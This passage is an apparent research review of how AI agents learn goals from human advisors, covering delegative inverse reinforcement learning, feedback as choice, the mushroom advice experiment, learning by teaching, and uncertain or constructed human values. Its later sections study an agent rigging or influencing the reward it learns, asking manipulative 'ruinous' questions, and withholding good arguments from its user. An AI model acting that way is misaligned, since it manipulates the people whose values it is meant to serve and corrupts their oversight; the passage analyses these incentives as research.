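Compared with Kosoy's finite environments, the gain is that the agent can handle an unlimited number of states, most of which it will see only once. Plaut and colleagues add that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but her theorem as published is in terms of the number of hypotheses. The more important difference is in what each agent achieves:

| Method | Advisor's obligation | Does the agent need to see rewards? | Whose performance the agent approaches |
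|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | Favour better actions, more sharply as t grows | No | The best possible policy |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Avoid traps and sometimes act optimally | Yes | The best possible policy |
| Asking a mentor for help | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | No | The mentor |

If the mentor always pressed button 1, the agent would do the same and receive no reward, because it copies the mentor's actions without inferring the reasons for them. Of the three approaches, only delegative inverse reinforcement learning lets the agent outperform its advisor without seeing rewards, and it also makes the strongest assumption about the advisor's choices.

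### Plans the advisor does not understand

All these results assume that the advisor's choices are worth learning from whenever the agent asks. Commenting on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda, a reader objected that an advisor can't judge a plan they don't understand, such as the design of a nuclear reactor.

Suppose the agent is partway through such a design and asks Alice, who is not a physicist, to choose the next component. If she picked at random from the catalogue, she would sometimes choose the best component, as a sane advisor must, but she would also sometimes choose a dangerous one, which a sane advisor never does. If she refused to build anything, she would avoid the danger, but she would never take the optimal action if the reactor is worth having. Because she doesn't know enough physics, she can meet either half of the definition but not both. She isn't β-rational either, since her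 most likely choice need not be a good one.

Kosoy replied that the advisor and the agent can keep a written record of their reasoning. Besides the catalogue and the half-finished blueprint, Alice would then have notes explaining what each part is for, which alternatives were rejected and why. In the model, writing a line can count as an action like any other, which the agent can take or delegate. The agent could therefore learn how Alice reasons from many small steps she understands, rather than from one large decision she doesn't.

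This is a substantial answer for plans that break into steps a careful person can check. Large engineering projects already work that way, since no single engineer holds the whole design in mind. The advisor's competence is then no longer limited to what she can take in at a glance. The theorems cover this case because her choices in them can depend on everything that has happened so far, including what has been written down.

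It doesn't remove the assumption about the advisor, though. Alice must still make good choices once she has read the record, and errors accumulate over a long argument. If the case for the reactor takes 2,000 steps and she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance that every accepted step is sound is about 14%. Independent checks could raise that chance, but only by catching errors that someone would recognise. Some engineering judgements rest on years of experience with how materials fail, and Alice doesn't gain that experience by reading the conclusion.

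The record also creates a new way to corrupt Alice's judgement. Writing a line is a harmless action only if the line can't mislead her, and an argument can persuade her without being correct. The 2017 theorem covers this case by assuming that she avoids anything that would corrupt her judgement. To do that here, she would have to notice that a series of plausible steps was misleading her, in a subject she has just learned from those same steps. Kosoy's reply therefore works for plans that Alice could have worked out herself with enough time and paper. For plans beyond that, a written record makes her approval easier to get, but her approval is no better as evidence that the reactor is safe.

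## Learning from advice given in words

In the full version of Kosoy's example, she would gain $100 by beating Kasparov at chess and lose $100 by losing to him. An agent that watches her turn down the game can't tell why she did, but it might find out by asking a single question.

Suppose the agent considers two explanations, and counts $100 as 10 points for someone who cares about money. In the first, she cares about money and is indifferent to chess. In the second, she is indifferent to money, but playing chess is worth −10 points to her. If she has one chance in 1,000 of winning, playing is worth −9.98 points under the money explanation and −10 under the chess explanation. By the softmax rule with β = 1, she declines with a probability above 0.9999 in both cases, so the agent learns almost nothing from her refusal. But the agent could ask her whether she would be glad to have played and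 won. That outcome is worth +10 points under the money explanation and −10 under the chess explanation, so a yes multiplies the odds in favour of money by about 22,000.

Kosoy compares judging an outcome to checking a solution in computer science, such as a finished sudoku, and bringing the outcome about to finding the solution. To use people's judgements, the agent needs a way to turn a sentence into evidence about reward.

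### A sentence as a choice from options

Jeon and colleagues treat a sentence, like a proxy reward, as a choice from a set of options that each stand for some robot behaviour. Their scheme also covers signals that people don't intend as messages:

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a proxy reward | The rewards they could have written | What the robot would do in the training environment with that reward |
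| Pushes the robot's arm | The pushes they could have given | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Gives an instruction | The instructions they could have given | Any path that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or leaving it alone | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Praises or scolds the robot | Praise, or scolding | The path the robot took, or the one the person expected |

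The robot has to translate a push, which happens at one moment, into a whole path, because the reward is defined over whole paths. If Alice pushes the arm 10 cm away from a vase, she presumably doesn't want a path with a sudden 10 cm spike. The robot therefore keeps the start and end of its path fixed and spreads the displacement smoothly over the moments in between. It then compares this path with the ones that other pushes would have produced.

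An instruction works in the same way. On the lawn with two routes, the dirt route has a reward of −6, and the grass route has a reward of −4 if grass is harmless or −10 if each grass cell carries a penalty of 3. Suppose Alice can say either "keep off the grass", which leaves only the dirt route, or "go whichever way you like", which leaves both. If grass is harmless, the two instructions have average rewards of −6 and −5, and she says "keep off the grass" with probability 0.27. If grass carries the penalty, the average rewards are −6 and −8, and the probability is 0.88. A robot that starts with equal odds and hears "keep off the grass" raises its probability that grass carries the penalty to 0.77.

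Her proxy reward raised it to 0.89, although the proxy and the sentence lead to the same route. The results differ because the other proxy, which she rejected, would certainly have sent the robot across the grass, while the vaguer sentence she rejected would have done so only half the time.

Because all the types of feedback have the same form, a robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each type. It can also work out which type to ask for. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations taught the robot most at the start, when it knew little, and comparisons between two paths were better for fine-tuning later. They add that the robot can learn from which type of feedback a person chooses. If someone switches it off instead of nudging it or speaking to it, the robot can infer that stopping was better than anything a nudge would have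 achieved.

### Instructions and descriptions

An advisor can tell an agent what to do or what matters. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) call these *instructions* and *descriptions*, and study them in a task where a guide advises tourists picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3 and a striped blue one −3. Each patch has three different kinds, and the tourist picks one.

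An instruction names a mushroom to take. A tourist who follows it literally takes that mushroom if the patch has one and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". The tourist rules out every set of weights that contradicts it, averages over the rest, and chooses a mushroom by softmax.

The guide sees only the first of the H patches that the tourist will visit. H is the *horizon*, and it measures how long the tourist will be acting without further help. An utterance is worth

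U = (1/H) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward over all possible patches

and the guide chooses utterances by the softmax rule, with U as the value. For example, suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). With the settings that Sumers and colleagues use for the tourist, the model gives:

| Utterance | Visible patch (H = 1) | All 84 possible patches | H = 4 | H = 10 |
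|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

If the tourist is visiting only this patch, the instruction is the best advice. It is nearly useless in later patches, because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom. If the tourist will visit four patches, the guide does best by warning against blue mushrooms, which helps in this patch and in others. If the tourist will visit ten, the best advice is about green mushrooms, although the visible patch contains none.

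Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found the same result across all possible patches when they simulated such guides in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. Once the horizon was longer than two patches, guides who could use both forms used only descriptions. At short horizons, instructions have a larger advantage when there are more mushrooms to choose from, because naming one feature often fails to single out the best of five.

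The remark about green also shows that Alice can use words to warn the robot about lava while standing on a lawn, which she can't do with her proxy reward. She still has to think of lava to give the warning.

### Working back from the sentence to the reward

A tourist who takes an instruction literally learns only which mushroom to take. A pragmatic listener infers the reward weights that would have led the guide to give that advice, much as the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work infers the true reward from a proxy. But the robot knows which environment its designer had in mind, while a listener usually doesn't know how far ahead the speaker was thinking.

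In simulations, Sumers and colleagues tested a listener that wrongly assumed its guide cared about more than the visible patch. The listener read general lessons into advice meant only for that patch, and did worse than if it had taken the words literally. Earlier work by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan had found a similar danger in assuming that people are teaching when they aren't.

The listener can avoid choosing a horizon by averaging over several:

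P(w | utterance, patch) ∝ P(w) × sum over H of P(H) × P(utterance | w, patch, H)

The form of the advice helps the listener infer the guide's horizon. In the example, "take the spotted red one" and "spotted is +1" favour the same mushroom, but guides with short horizons tend to give instructions. The listener mostly concludes from the instruction that this mushroom is better than the other two in the patch, whereas it concludes from the description that the guide was probably also thinking of other patches and that spots are valuable in general.

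A pragmatic listener also learns from what the guide leaves out. After hearing "green is +2", it doubts that any texture is worth +2 or −2, because a guide with a longer horizon would have been about as likely to mention such a texture. This inference is reasonable if the guide knows every value and has all the possible patches in mind, but it could be dangerous with Alice. If she tells the robot that grass is bad and the robot believes she was thinking of every place it might go, it will take her silence about lava as a sign that lava matters little. In inverse reward design, the robot didn't draw this conclusion from her silence, because it knew that her map had no lava on it.

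### The mushroom experiment

Sumers and colleagues tested the model with people acting as guides. They recruited 119 participants online, taught them the value of each feature, and kept the 99 who passed tests of comprehension and attention. Each of the 99 advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 utterances in total. For each tourist, participants saw one patch and knew whether the tourist would go on to visit zero, one or three others. They composed their advice from menus offering nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and received no feedback on how the tourists used it.

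Most participants gave instructions when the tourist was visiting a single patch and descriptions when there were more to come. According to the appendix, 93 of the 99 used both forms (the main text puts it at 96). The researchers then gave the utterances to different simulated listeners. They measured the average reward each would earn over all 84 possible patches, and separately the regret of a learner that started from the listener's beliefs and improved them by trial and error over 25 choices:

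| Listener | Average reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Picking at random would earn 0 on average, and always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. After a single utterance, the best listener earned a little over half of that maximum. The listener that inferred the horizon did about as well as the one that knew it. The researchers chose the speaker's β by how well these two listeners did on the same data, which favours them slightly, but values of 2 to 5 gave almost the same result.

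Nearly all the benefit of pragmatic reasoning came from the 1,203 instructions, where it raised the average reward by 0.42. For the 1,569 descriptions, it lowered the average reward by 0.07. This loss occurred because the speaker model assumes that guides exaggerate whenever it helps the tourist. In the earlier table, the false statement "spotted is +2" is worth more to the tourist than the true "spotted is +1", because it makes a literal tourist more likely to take the right mushroom. A listener who expects such exaggeration can't take any stated number literally. The participants almost always told the truth, so a listener would have learned more by believing them.

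A practical agent could therefore reason pragmatically about instructions and take honest descriptions more literally. But these guides knew the exact value of every feature, because the researchers had just taught them. They also chose from a short list of unambiguous sentences and spoke only once to each tourist. Real advisors can give longer and subtler advice, but they may not know their own values as precisely.

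### When the agent does not know what the words mean

The simulated listeners already knew what the guide's words meant. A robot in a kitchen or garden may have to work out what words refer to from the same sentences that tell it what to do. Rubavicius, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025) study such a learner in *Learning Neuro-symbolic Dialogue Strategies for Interactive Symbol Grounding*. Each time the teacher speaks, the learner has to update its beliefs about which words refer to which objects, given what those objects look like. The task is harder if the learner starts without a concept it needs.

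A warning can help before the learner fully understands it. Suppose Alice says that lava is worth −100 per cell, and her robot thinks "lava" is equally likely to mean the red ground or the blue ground. If the other ground has an expected weight of zero, both colours now have an expected weight of −50. In the earlier example, an expected-reward planner went around the red ground whenever its mean weight was below −2, so the robot now avoids the red ground. It also avoids the blue ground, perhaps needlessly, until Alice points at the red ground and says "that's lava". The warning fails if the robot cannot tell lava from dirt, because it then cannot link the word to a particular kind of ground.

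### Learning by teaching

When Alice answers a question or gives an instruction, the information flows from her to the agent. Kosoy proposes a protocol called *Learning By Teaching*, in which the agent also learns by giving advice. It involves two people. The *operator* takes actions in the world, and the *advisor* tells the operator things that may help. At any moment, the agent chooses one of three modes:

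- **Mode I:** the advisor advises, the operator acts, and the agent only watches.
- **Mode II:** the agent takes the advisor's place and advises the operator.
- **Mode III:** the agent takes the operator's place and acts directly.

Everyone sees what happens in the world. The advisor's messages would probably be in ordinary language, and the agent doesn't know in advance what they mean, so it has to learn their meaning as well as the operator's goal.

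Kosoy illustrates the benefit with a puzzle that people can't always solve. The operator has two networks of points and has to pair each point in one with a point in the other, so that connected points in one network correspond to connected points in the other. With 20 points in each network, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, but checking one means comparing only 190 pairs of points. An agent that watches the operator struggle may never learn the task. In Mode II, it can guess several tasks, solve each one and show the operator the answers. If the operator adopts one of the answers, the agent has learned the task and can do it alone from then on.

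This addresses the Kasparov problem because the agent gives the person a new ability and then watches how they use it. Someone who has just been given a winning move can show whether they wanted to win by playing it or ignoring it.

The agent can do harm in two of the modes, since bad advice can be as damaging as a bad action. Some advice might corrupt the operator. Kosoy suggests using the safety check from delegative reinforcement learning, which here would let the agent give only advice that the human advisor might have given. But a human advisor would almost never come up with the correct pairing of 20 points, so a strict version of the check would block the message that makes the protocol useful. A looser check could allow any message of a familiar kind, such as a list of pairings, but someone would then have to show that every message of that kind is safe.

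The agent also depends on the operator to recognise good advice. If the operator can't check the advice, a change in their behaviour shows only that it was persuasive, not that it was good. A pairing of points is easy to check, but investment advice that pays off in 20 years is much harder to check. Kosoy presents the protocol as a proposal and proves no theorem about it. The missing result is a bound on the agent's losses that holds when the agent starts out not knowing what the advice means, and that allows the agent to do much better than the people it learns from.

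### Questions that can go wrong

Kosoy's *dialogic reinforcement learning* concentrates on the risk of asking. In a simplified version, the agent may ask any number of questions before it takes a single action, which earns a reward between 0 and 1 and ends the game. A question has a fixed formal meaning, and its answer is a number, such as the reward that the user expects from an action. The agent attaches an *annotation* to each question, which could be an explanation of it in ordinary language. A question with its annotation can turn out in three ways:

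- the user answers it;
- the user can't answer it, and the agent learns nothing from it about the user's expectations;
- asking it is ruinous, and the game ends with a reward of zero.

Whether a question can be answered may depend on its annotation. A question could be ruinous if it misleads or manipulates the user so badly that their later answers are worthless.

For example, suppose the user expects 0.9 from one of two actions and 0.1 from the other, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it guesses, it earns 0.5 on average. If a single question would settle the matter, it should ask as long as the risk of ruin is below 44%. But small risks add up over a long conversation. If the agent needs ten questions, each with a 5% risk, it has a 60% chance of getting through them and earns 0.54 on average. If it needs twelve, it would do better to guess.

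The game scores the agent by what the user expects, so a user with false beliefs about the world passes them on to the agent. It also assumes that the user's beliefs don't change during the conversation. Kosoy leaves even this simplified problem open. She asks for assumptions under which an agent that asks few questions can do almost as well as one that knows the user's beliefs, and for proofs of when no algorithm can. The example suggests why some assumption about ruinous questions is unavoidable. If any question might be ruinous and nothing indicates which ones are, the agent can't safely find out by asking.

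### A plausible rule that made learning worse

Advice that sounds harmless can hurt an agent that uses it in the wrong way. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. In the simplest version, with no enemies, an agent learned to play well without help. The researchers then gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" in advance, by raising its estimate of the value of going up while on a ladder. By their account, the agent began climbing down so that it could climb up again, and it got stuck in this loop.

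Their measurements are less clear-cut than this account. They had the language model GPT-5 write three rules for good play and counted how many each trained agent followed. Agents with no help, with the ladder rule alone, and with *reward shaping* alone (extra rewards for progress) all followed three. Only combining the ladder rule with reward shaping lowered the score, to two. The scores therefore don't confirm that the ladder rule does harm by itself, and the evidence for that is their description of the agent's behaviour.

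The person who gave the rule wanted the kangaroo to reach her baby, and going up was a means to that end. The training procedure rewarded climbing itself, which led to the loop because every trip down created another chance to collect the reward. An agent that treated the rule as evidence would have considered why someone would give it. A likely reason is that something worth reaching is at the top, in which case the agent would gain nothing by climbing down and up again.

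Golivand and colleagues got better results when the agent asked for advice as it learned. After each round of training, it found the situation in which its choice of action was closest to random and asked an expert about it, up to three times in Kangaroo and five times in the submarine game Seaquest. In one condition, the expert named only the preferred action. In the other, the expert also gave the reason, by picking out the facts that mattered. For instance, the advice to move up in Seaquest depends on the oxygen being low, whatever else is on the screen. The agents followed these shares of the rules on GPT-5's lists:

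| Game | No advice | Action only | Action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo with an enemy monkey | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Seaquest (simplified) | 21% | 44% | 75% |

When the game included the monkey, giving the ladder rule in advance left the score at 25%, the same as with no advice. Giving a reason worked better, which agrees with the mushroom model, where a description is more useful than an instruction once the agent has to act alone. An agent that knows the reason for an action can check whether that reason applies on other screens, instead of having to guess which screens are similar.

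The experiments don't show that the agent chose the right moments to ask. The researchers did not test the same number of requests at random moments, so the benefit could have come from the advice itself rather than its timing. The lists of rules were also short, so in Kangaroo with the monkey, going from 75% to 100% means following one more rule.

### Language models as listeners

An agent can avoid much of the work of learning its advisor's language by using a language model to interpret the advisor's words. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses one to turn a user's words into a reward. Before training, the user describes the behaviour they want or gives a few examples. During training, a model such as GPT-3 compares the agent's behaviour with the user's prompt and outputs a reward, which the agent learns from in the usual way. In all three tasks tested,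 these agents served the user's objectives better than agents whose reward function came from supervised learning.

The prompt works as a proxy reward written in words. It is much easier to write than a list of weights, and the model can add common knowledge that the user left out. If Alice asked for a quick drive that keeps off the grass, a capable model would probably still give a low score to driving into lava, as long as the description of the robot's behaviour mentions the lava. But the agent treats this score as its goal and keeps no posterior over what Alice might have meant, so if the model misinterprets her prompt, the agent optimises for the wrong goal.

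Common knowledge also covers only what people tend to share. A model may have learned that most travellers dislike overnight flights, but it has to learn from the conversation that Alice would pay $3 to avoid one. People reveal a lot in conversation without being asked. When someone rephrases a request or replies "no, the other one" instead of moving on, the last attempt probably failed. A model can often detect this even when it can't do the task, because people express dissatisfaction in similar ways whatever the subject.

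Learning to ask good questions is harder if the model receives a reward only for the final result. A model that uses answers poorly gains nothing by asking. If it seldom asks, it gets little practice in using answers and can remain stuck. Rewarding each question for how much the answer improves the model's picture of the user restores the incentive to ask, but it also rewards the model for continuing to ask Alice about preferences that don't affect her flight.

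## When the advisor's own values are uncertain or changing

Unlike the guides in the mushroom experiment, Alice has no list of what everything is worth. She may be unsure of the facts, such as whether the red ground would damage the robot. She may know what a shortcut through a meadow would do to the flowers but be unsure how much flowers matter. Or she may have no view about flowers until someone asks her, and then give an answer that depends on how the question is worded. Any of these could make her hesitate, but they call for different help. Information resolves doubt about facts, and time to think may resolve doubt about values. If she has no settled view, an agent that presses her for an answer may choose it for her by how it words the question.

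### Unsure of the facts

Kosoy's delegation theorem in effect requires the advisor to know the true environment. A corollary in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relaxes this requirement. Each of the agent's hypotheses now includes the advisor's beliefs, which assign a probability to each possible environment. The advisor must still make serious mistakes much more rarely than minor ones, but seriousness now means the loss the advisor expects, which may differ from the actual loss.

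The agent must also treat the advisor's beliefs as *calibrated*. In other words, once it knows what the advisor believes, it gives each environment the same probability as the advisor does. Corollary 1 then says that, as the time scale t grows,

(best attainable expected U by the advisor's beliefs) − (the agent's expected U by the advisor's beliefs) → 0

Suppose Alice's machine has a blue button that gives a reward of 0.6 every round. She thinks the red button has a 90% chance of giving 1 every round and a 10% chance of being a trap that permanently ends all rewards. By her beliefs, the red button's expected reward is 0.9 per round, so the agent learns to press it. If it is a trap, the agent ends up with nothing, but the corollary still holds because it concerns only what she could expect beforehand. Nobody could guarantee more, since the only way to test the red button is to press it.

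Kosoy's Corollary 2 gives a stronger result if an agent can learn, without lasting harm, which of the advisor's possible environments is real. If the red button in the bad case merely paid nothing, the agent could press it, see that no coin came out and switch to blue. It would then earn close to the most the real machine allowed, whether that was 1 or 0.6.

The mathematics requires only that the agent treat Alice's beliefs as calibrated, even if they aren't. If half the buttons she considers 90% safe are traps, the red button is worth 0.5 and the agent still presses it. An agent that knew she was overconfident could do better, but the corollary doesn't cover such an agent.

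### Unsure which values are right

Now suppose Alice knows all the relevant facts and is deciding where to donate some money. Option A would protect a large population of wild insects. It is worth 10 points if insects matter morally and 0 if they don't. Option B would fund a clinic and is worth 6 either way. Alice thinks each moral view is 50% likely to be right and chooses by expected value. Option A has an expected value of 5, so she chooses B.

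An agent watching her would learn that B is worth more to her than A, but not that she has any doubts. If p is the probability she gives to a moral view v, and r_v is the reward function under that view, she values an option at

sum over views of p(v) × r_v(option)

which is itself an ordinary reward function, the average of the rewards she considers possible. She therefore behaves exactly like someone who is certain of that average. This remains true if she chooses by the softmax rule, because the rule depends only on the values of the options. However many one-off choices the agent watches, it can learn only the average.

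These three advisors would all make the same choice between A and B:

| What the advisor believes about A | Average value of A | Value if the advisor could settle the question first | Gain from settling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 5 for certain | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Worth 10 or 0, equally likely | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Worth 20 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0 | 5 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

Alice is in the second row. If she first found out which view was right, she would choose A half the time and get 10, and choose B the other half and get 6, for an average of 8. An agent that mistakes her for the person in the first row treats her choice as final, so it has no reason to help her think. It donates to the clinic and loses 2 points on average.

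The agent can detect her doubt when she gives up time to reduce it. If she spends 1 point's worth of time reading about insect minds before she decides, the agent can rule out the first row. The reading can be worth that time without being conclusive. A source that is right 80% of the time would raise the value of A to 8 or lower it to 2, so she could expect (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 points, 1 more than without it. She might also reveal her doubt by saying that she is unsure, or by choosing differently after an argument that changed none of the facts. Hesitation is weaker evidence, since people also hesitate when tired or when two options are nearly equal.

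The agent can use this evidence only if its hypotheses include people who are unsure of their own values. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people know their own values, so an agent built for it would have to attribute Alice's reading to chance or a liking for books.

The calculation also treats a point on one moral view as equal to a point on the other. If points on the first view counted double, A would be worth 20 or 0 and B 12 or 6. The averages would be 10 and 9, so she would choose the insects. More evidence about her doubts may not resolve this difficulty, because we can't tell from her choices whether she finds a view more probable or thinks more is at stake if it is true.

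### Finding out by trying

Some doubts about values disappear with experience. A person rearranging a desk may not know which layout suits them until they have worked with a few. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot that helps such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machine levers, or arms, with unknown average payouts. In each round, the human requests an arm, the robot sees the request and decides which arm to pull, and only the human sees the payout.

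If the human already knew the best arm and requested it more often than any other, the robot could just pull the most requested arm. If two arms' average payouts differ by 0.5 and requests split 60 to 40, Chan and colleagues' bound limits the expected total loss to about 25 points, however long the game lasts. Someone learning the payouts without help can't do as well, because their expected loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

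The same robot can fail badly with a human who is still learning. Suppose one arm is known to yield 0.5 points on average, and the other, which neither has tried, yields 1 point with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The human tries the new arm, gets nothing, and goes back to the familiar one. If the robot interprets this as a settled preference and also sticks with the familiar arm, neither of them tries the better arm again, and they lose an average of 0.3 points in every later round.

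A better robot occasionally pulls every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm the human has requested most. This gives the human enough experience of each arm to judge it. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round goes to zero if the human requests the arm with the best record to date more often than any other arm.

People who learn well alone aren't always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to repeat an arm after a win and switch to a random other arm after a loss. A person using this strategy alone never stops wasting pulls. But a robot can infer from each request whether the last pull was rewarded, so it can keep its own records and play as well as if it had seen every reward.

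In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, people using this strategy with a robot's help had a regret of 3.5, against 3.2 for the best strategy playing alone. The researchers trained one robot for each way of learning, and another that assumed the human already knew the best arm. The table gives the change in total reward when each robot helped:

| How the human chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the human already knows |
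|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The small loss in the last row with the right model comes from imperfect training, since a perfectly trained robot could at least have copied the human. With the wrong model, the robot did harm in four of the five cases. A robot trained for the human in the first row helped all four weaker learners, so an approximate model of learning can be much better than none.

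In another version, the robot could see what the human would choose only by letting them choose. The trained robot first pulled the arms evenly to give the human experience, then watched the human choose, and finally acted on what it had seen. With Alice's desk, the robot would set up a few layouts she hadn't thought of, and only then draw conclusions from the one she uses.

All the humans here were simulated, and their payouts came from fixed averages, so they discovered their preferences without changing them. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who dislike risk, in a setting where the robot can observe the class of each reward and so tell how much an arm's results vary. Neither model covers Alice's donation, because she wouldn't learn whether the insects matter by protecting them, the way she learns how comfortable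 a desk is by trying it out.

### No settled values

The discussion so far has assumed that Alice has an answer to find, but on some questions there may be none until somebody asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even if the figures are equivalent. They may rank two options one way when choosing between them and another way when pricing each. Choosing an option can itself make a person like it more, mostly when the preference was weak to begin with. An agent that delegates a decision to Alice and watches what she does may therefore help create the preference it records.

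The wording of a question also affects what an agent learns from the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. The researchers reworded the comparison question to match a particular model of how people judge. A wording that drew attention to the change in expected reward led to better reward functions, while one based on regret had mixed results. The researchers could judge the wordings because they had a target reward function to compare the results with. If Alice has no settled values, there is no such target, so neither wording counts as distorting her answers.

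The advisor's preferences may also be *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Suppose she can't rank a career in law against one in music and would pick each half the time. If she considered them equally good, adding a $1,000 bonus to the law job would make her prefer it. If her preferences are incomplete, she still can't rank the two careers, even though she prefers the law job with the bonus to the same job without it.

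The softmax model can't represent her choices. If she takes the better-paid law job over the ordinary one 99% of the time, and values the ordinary one and music equally, the model predicts that she will also take the better-paid job over music 99% of the time. But she still chooses music half the time. An agent restricted to this model has to conclude that some of her choices were mistakes.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy rejects the general objection that humans have no utility function (a consistent numerical scale of value). She finds the evidence of irrational behaviour unconvincing and defends expected utility mainly by pointing to the large body of successful theory built on it, including control theory and game theory. That success is a good reason to use expected utility for designing agents, but it doesn't imply that Alice has a hidden ranking of law and music for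 an agent to discover.

Kosoy has also suggested that if a person's beliefs are so incoherent that several interpretations are equally plausible, learning any of them should be good enough. The same reasoning could apply to values when the interpretations lead to similar actions, or when Alice can easily reverse the result. It is much less reassuring when Alice is choosing a career, because picking an interpretation means making the decision for her.

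### A game between successive selves

Kosoy calls users *fickle* if they change their minds in ways that Bayesian updating may not explain. Such users were a central difficulty for her dialogic reinforcement learning. To address this, she proposes treating the user at each moment as a separate player in a game.

There is one player for every possible history of actions and observations. Each player controls only the AI's action at that point, and its payoff depends on the beliefs and reward function the person would have then. An *equilibrium* is a policy in which no player can gain by deviating, given what the others do. The agent's regret is the total loss from its choices compared with equilibrium, measured by the payoffs of the players whose histories actually occurred. For a person who updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem, this agrees with the ordinary definition of regret.

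Suppose Alice can have the AI donate to the clinic on Monday or wait until Tuesday, and waiting subtracts half a point. On Monday, she is evenly split on whether insects matter. If she expects to settle the question by reading overnight, Monday's player values waiting at 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, and the AI waits. If she instead expects an advertising campaign to make her care about insects whether or not they matter, Monday's player knows that Tuesday's player will choose the insects. By Monday's beliefs, waiting is then worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the AI donates to the clinic at once, which is worth 6.

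The game therefore gives the AI a reason to help Alice learn more about her values and to avoid changing them. But Monday's Alice decides what counts as learning and what counts as change. If she dismisses every argument about insects as propaganda, the AI has a reason to keep even good arguments from her.

Kosoy also points out that the regret bound guarantees nothing if the person's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model accurately. An AI might then understand people well enough to exploit some of their patterns without understanding why it shouldn't.

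### Steering what it learns

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it can gain by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easy and earns 10 points if banking is the goal, while becoming a doctor is harder and earns 1 point if medicine is the goal.

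Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother leads to 10 points and asking the father leads to 1, so the child asks the mother. A 1-point penalty for asking her, whichever career turns out to be right, would make her the worse parent to ask under either goal. The child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, meaning that the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to end up with.

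A learning process that can't be rigged in this sense may still let the agent influence which reward it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can press a button so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance of ending up with a reward for white winning is one half whether or not it presses the button, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent presses the button because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

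A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the environment fixes the reward function and the agent can only find out what it is. If both parents always agree, asking either one just reveals the answer.

They tested the difference on a small grid, with money to the north for a banker and a stethoscope to the south for a doctor. The father was one step from the start and the mother two, and each step cost 0.1 points. They took the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with a *counterfactual* one, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked:

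| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it counts on | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

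In the first row, the learner makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could predict. In the second, it avoids asking because its goal remains an even mixture of the two careers until someone answers, and that mixture still gives it half the banker's reward.

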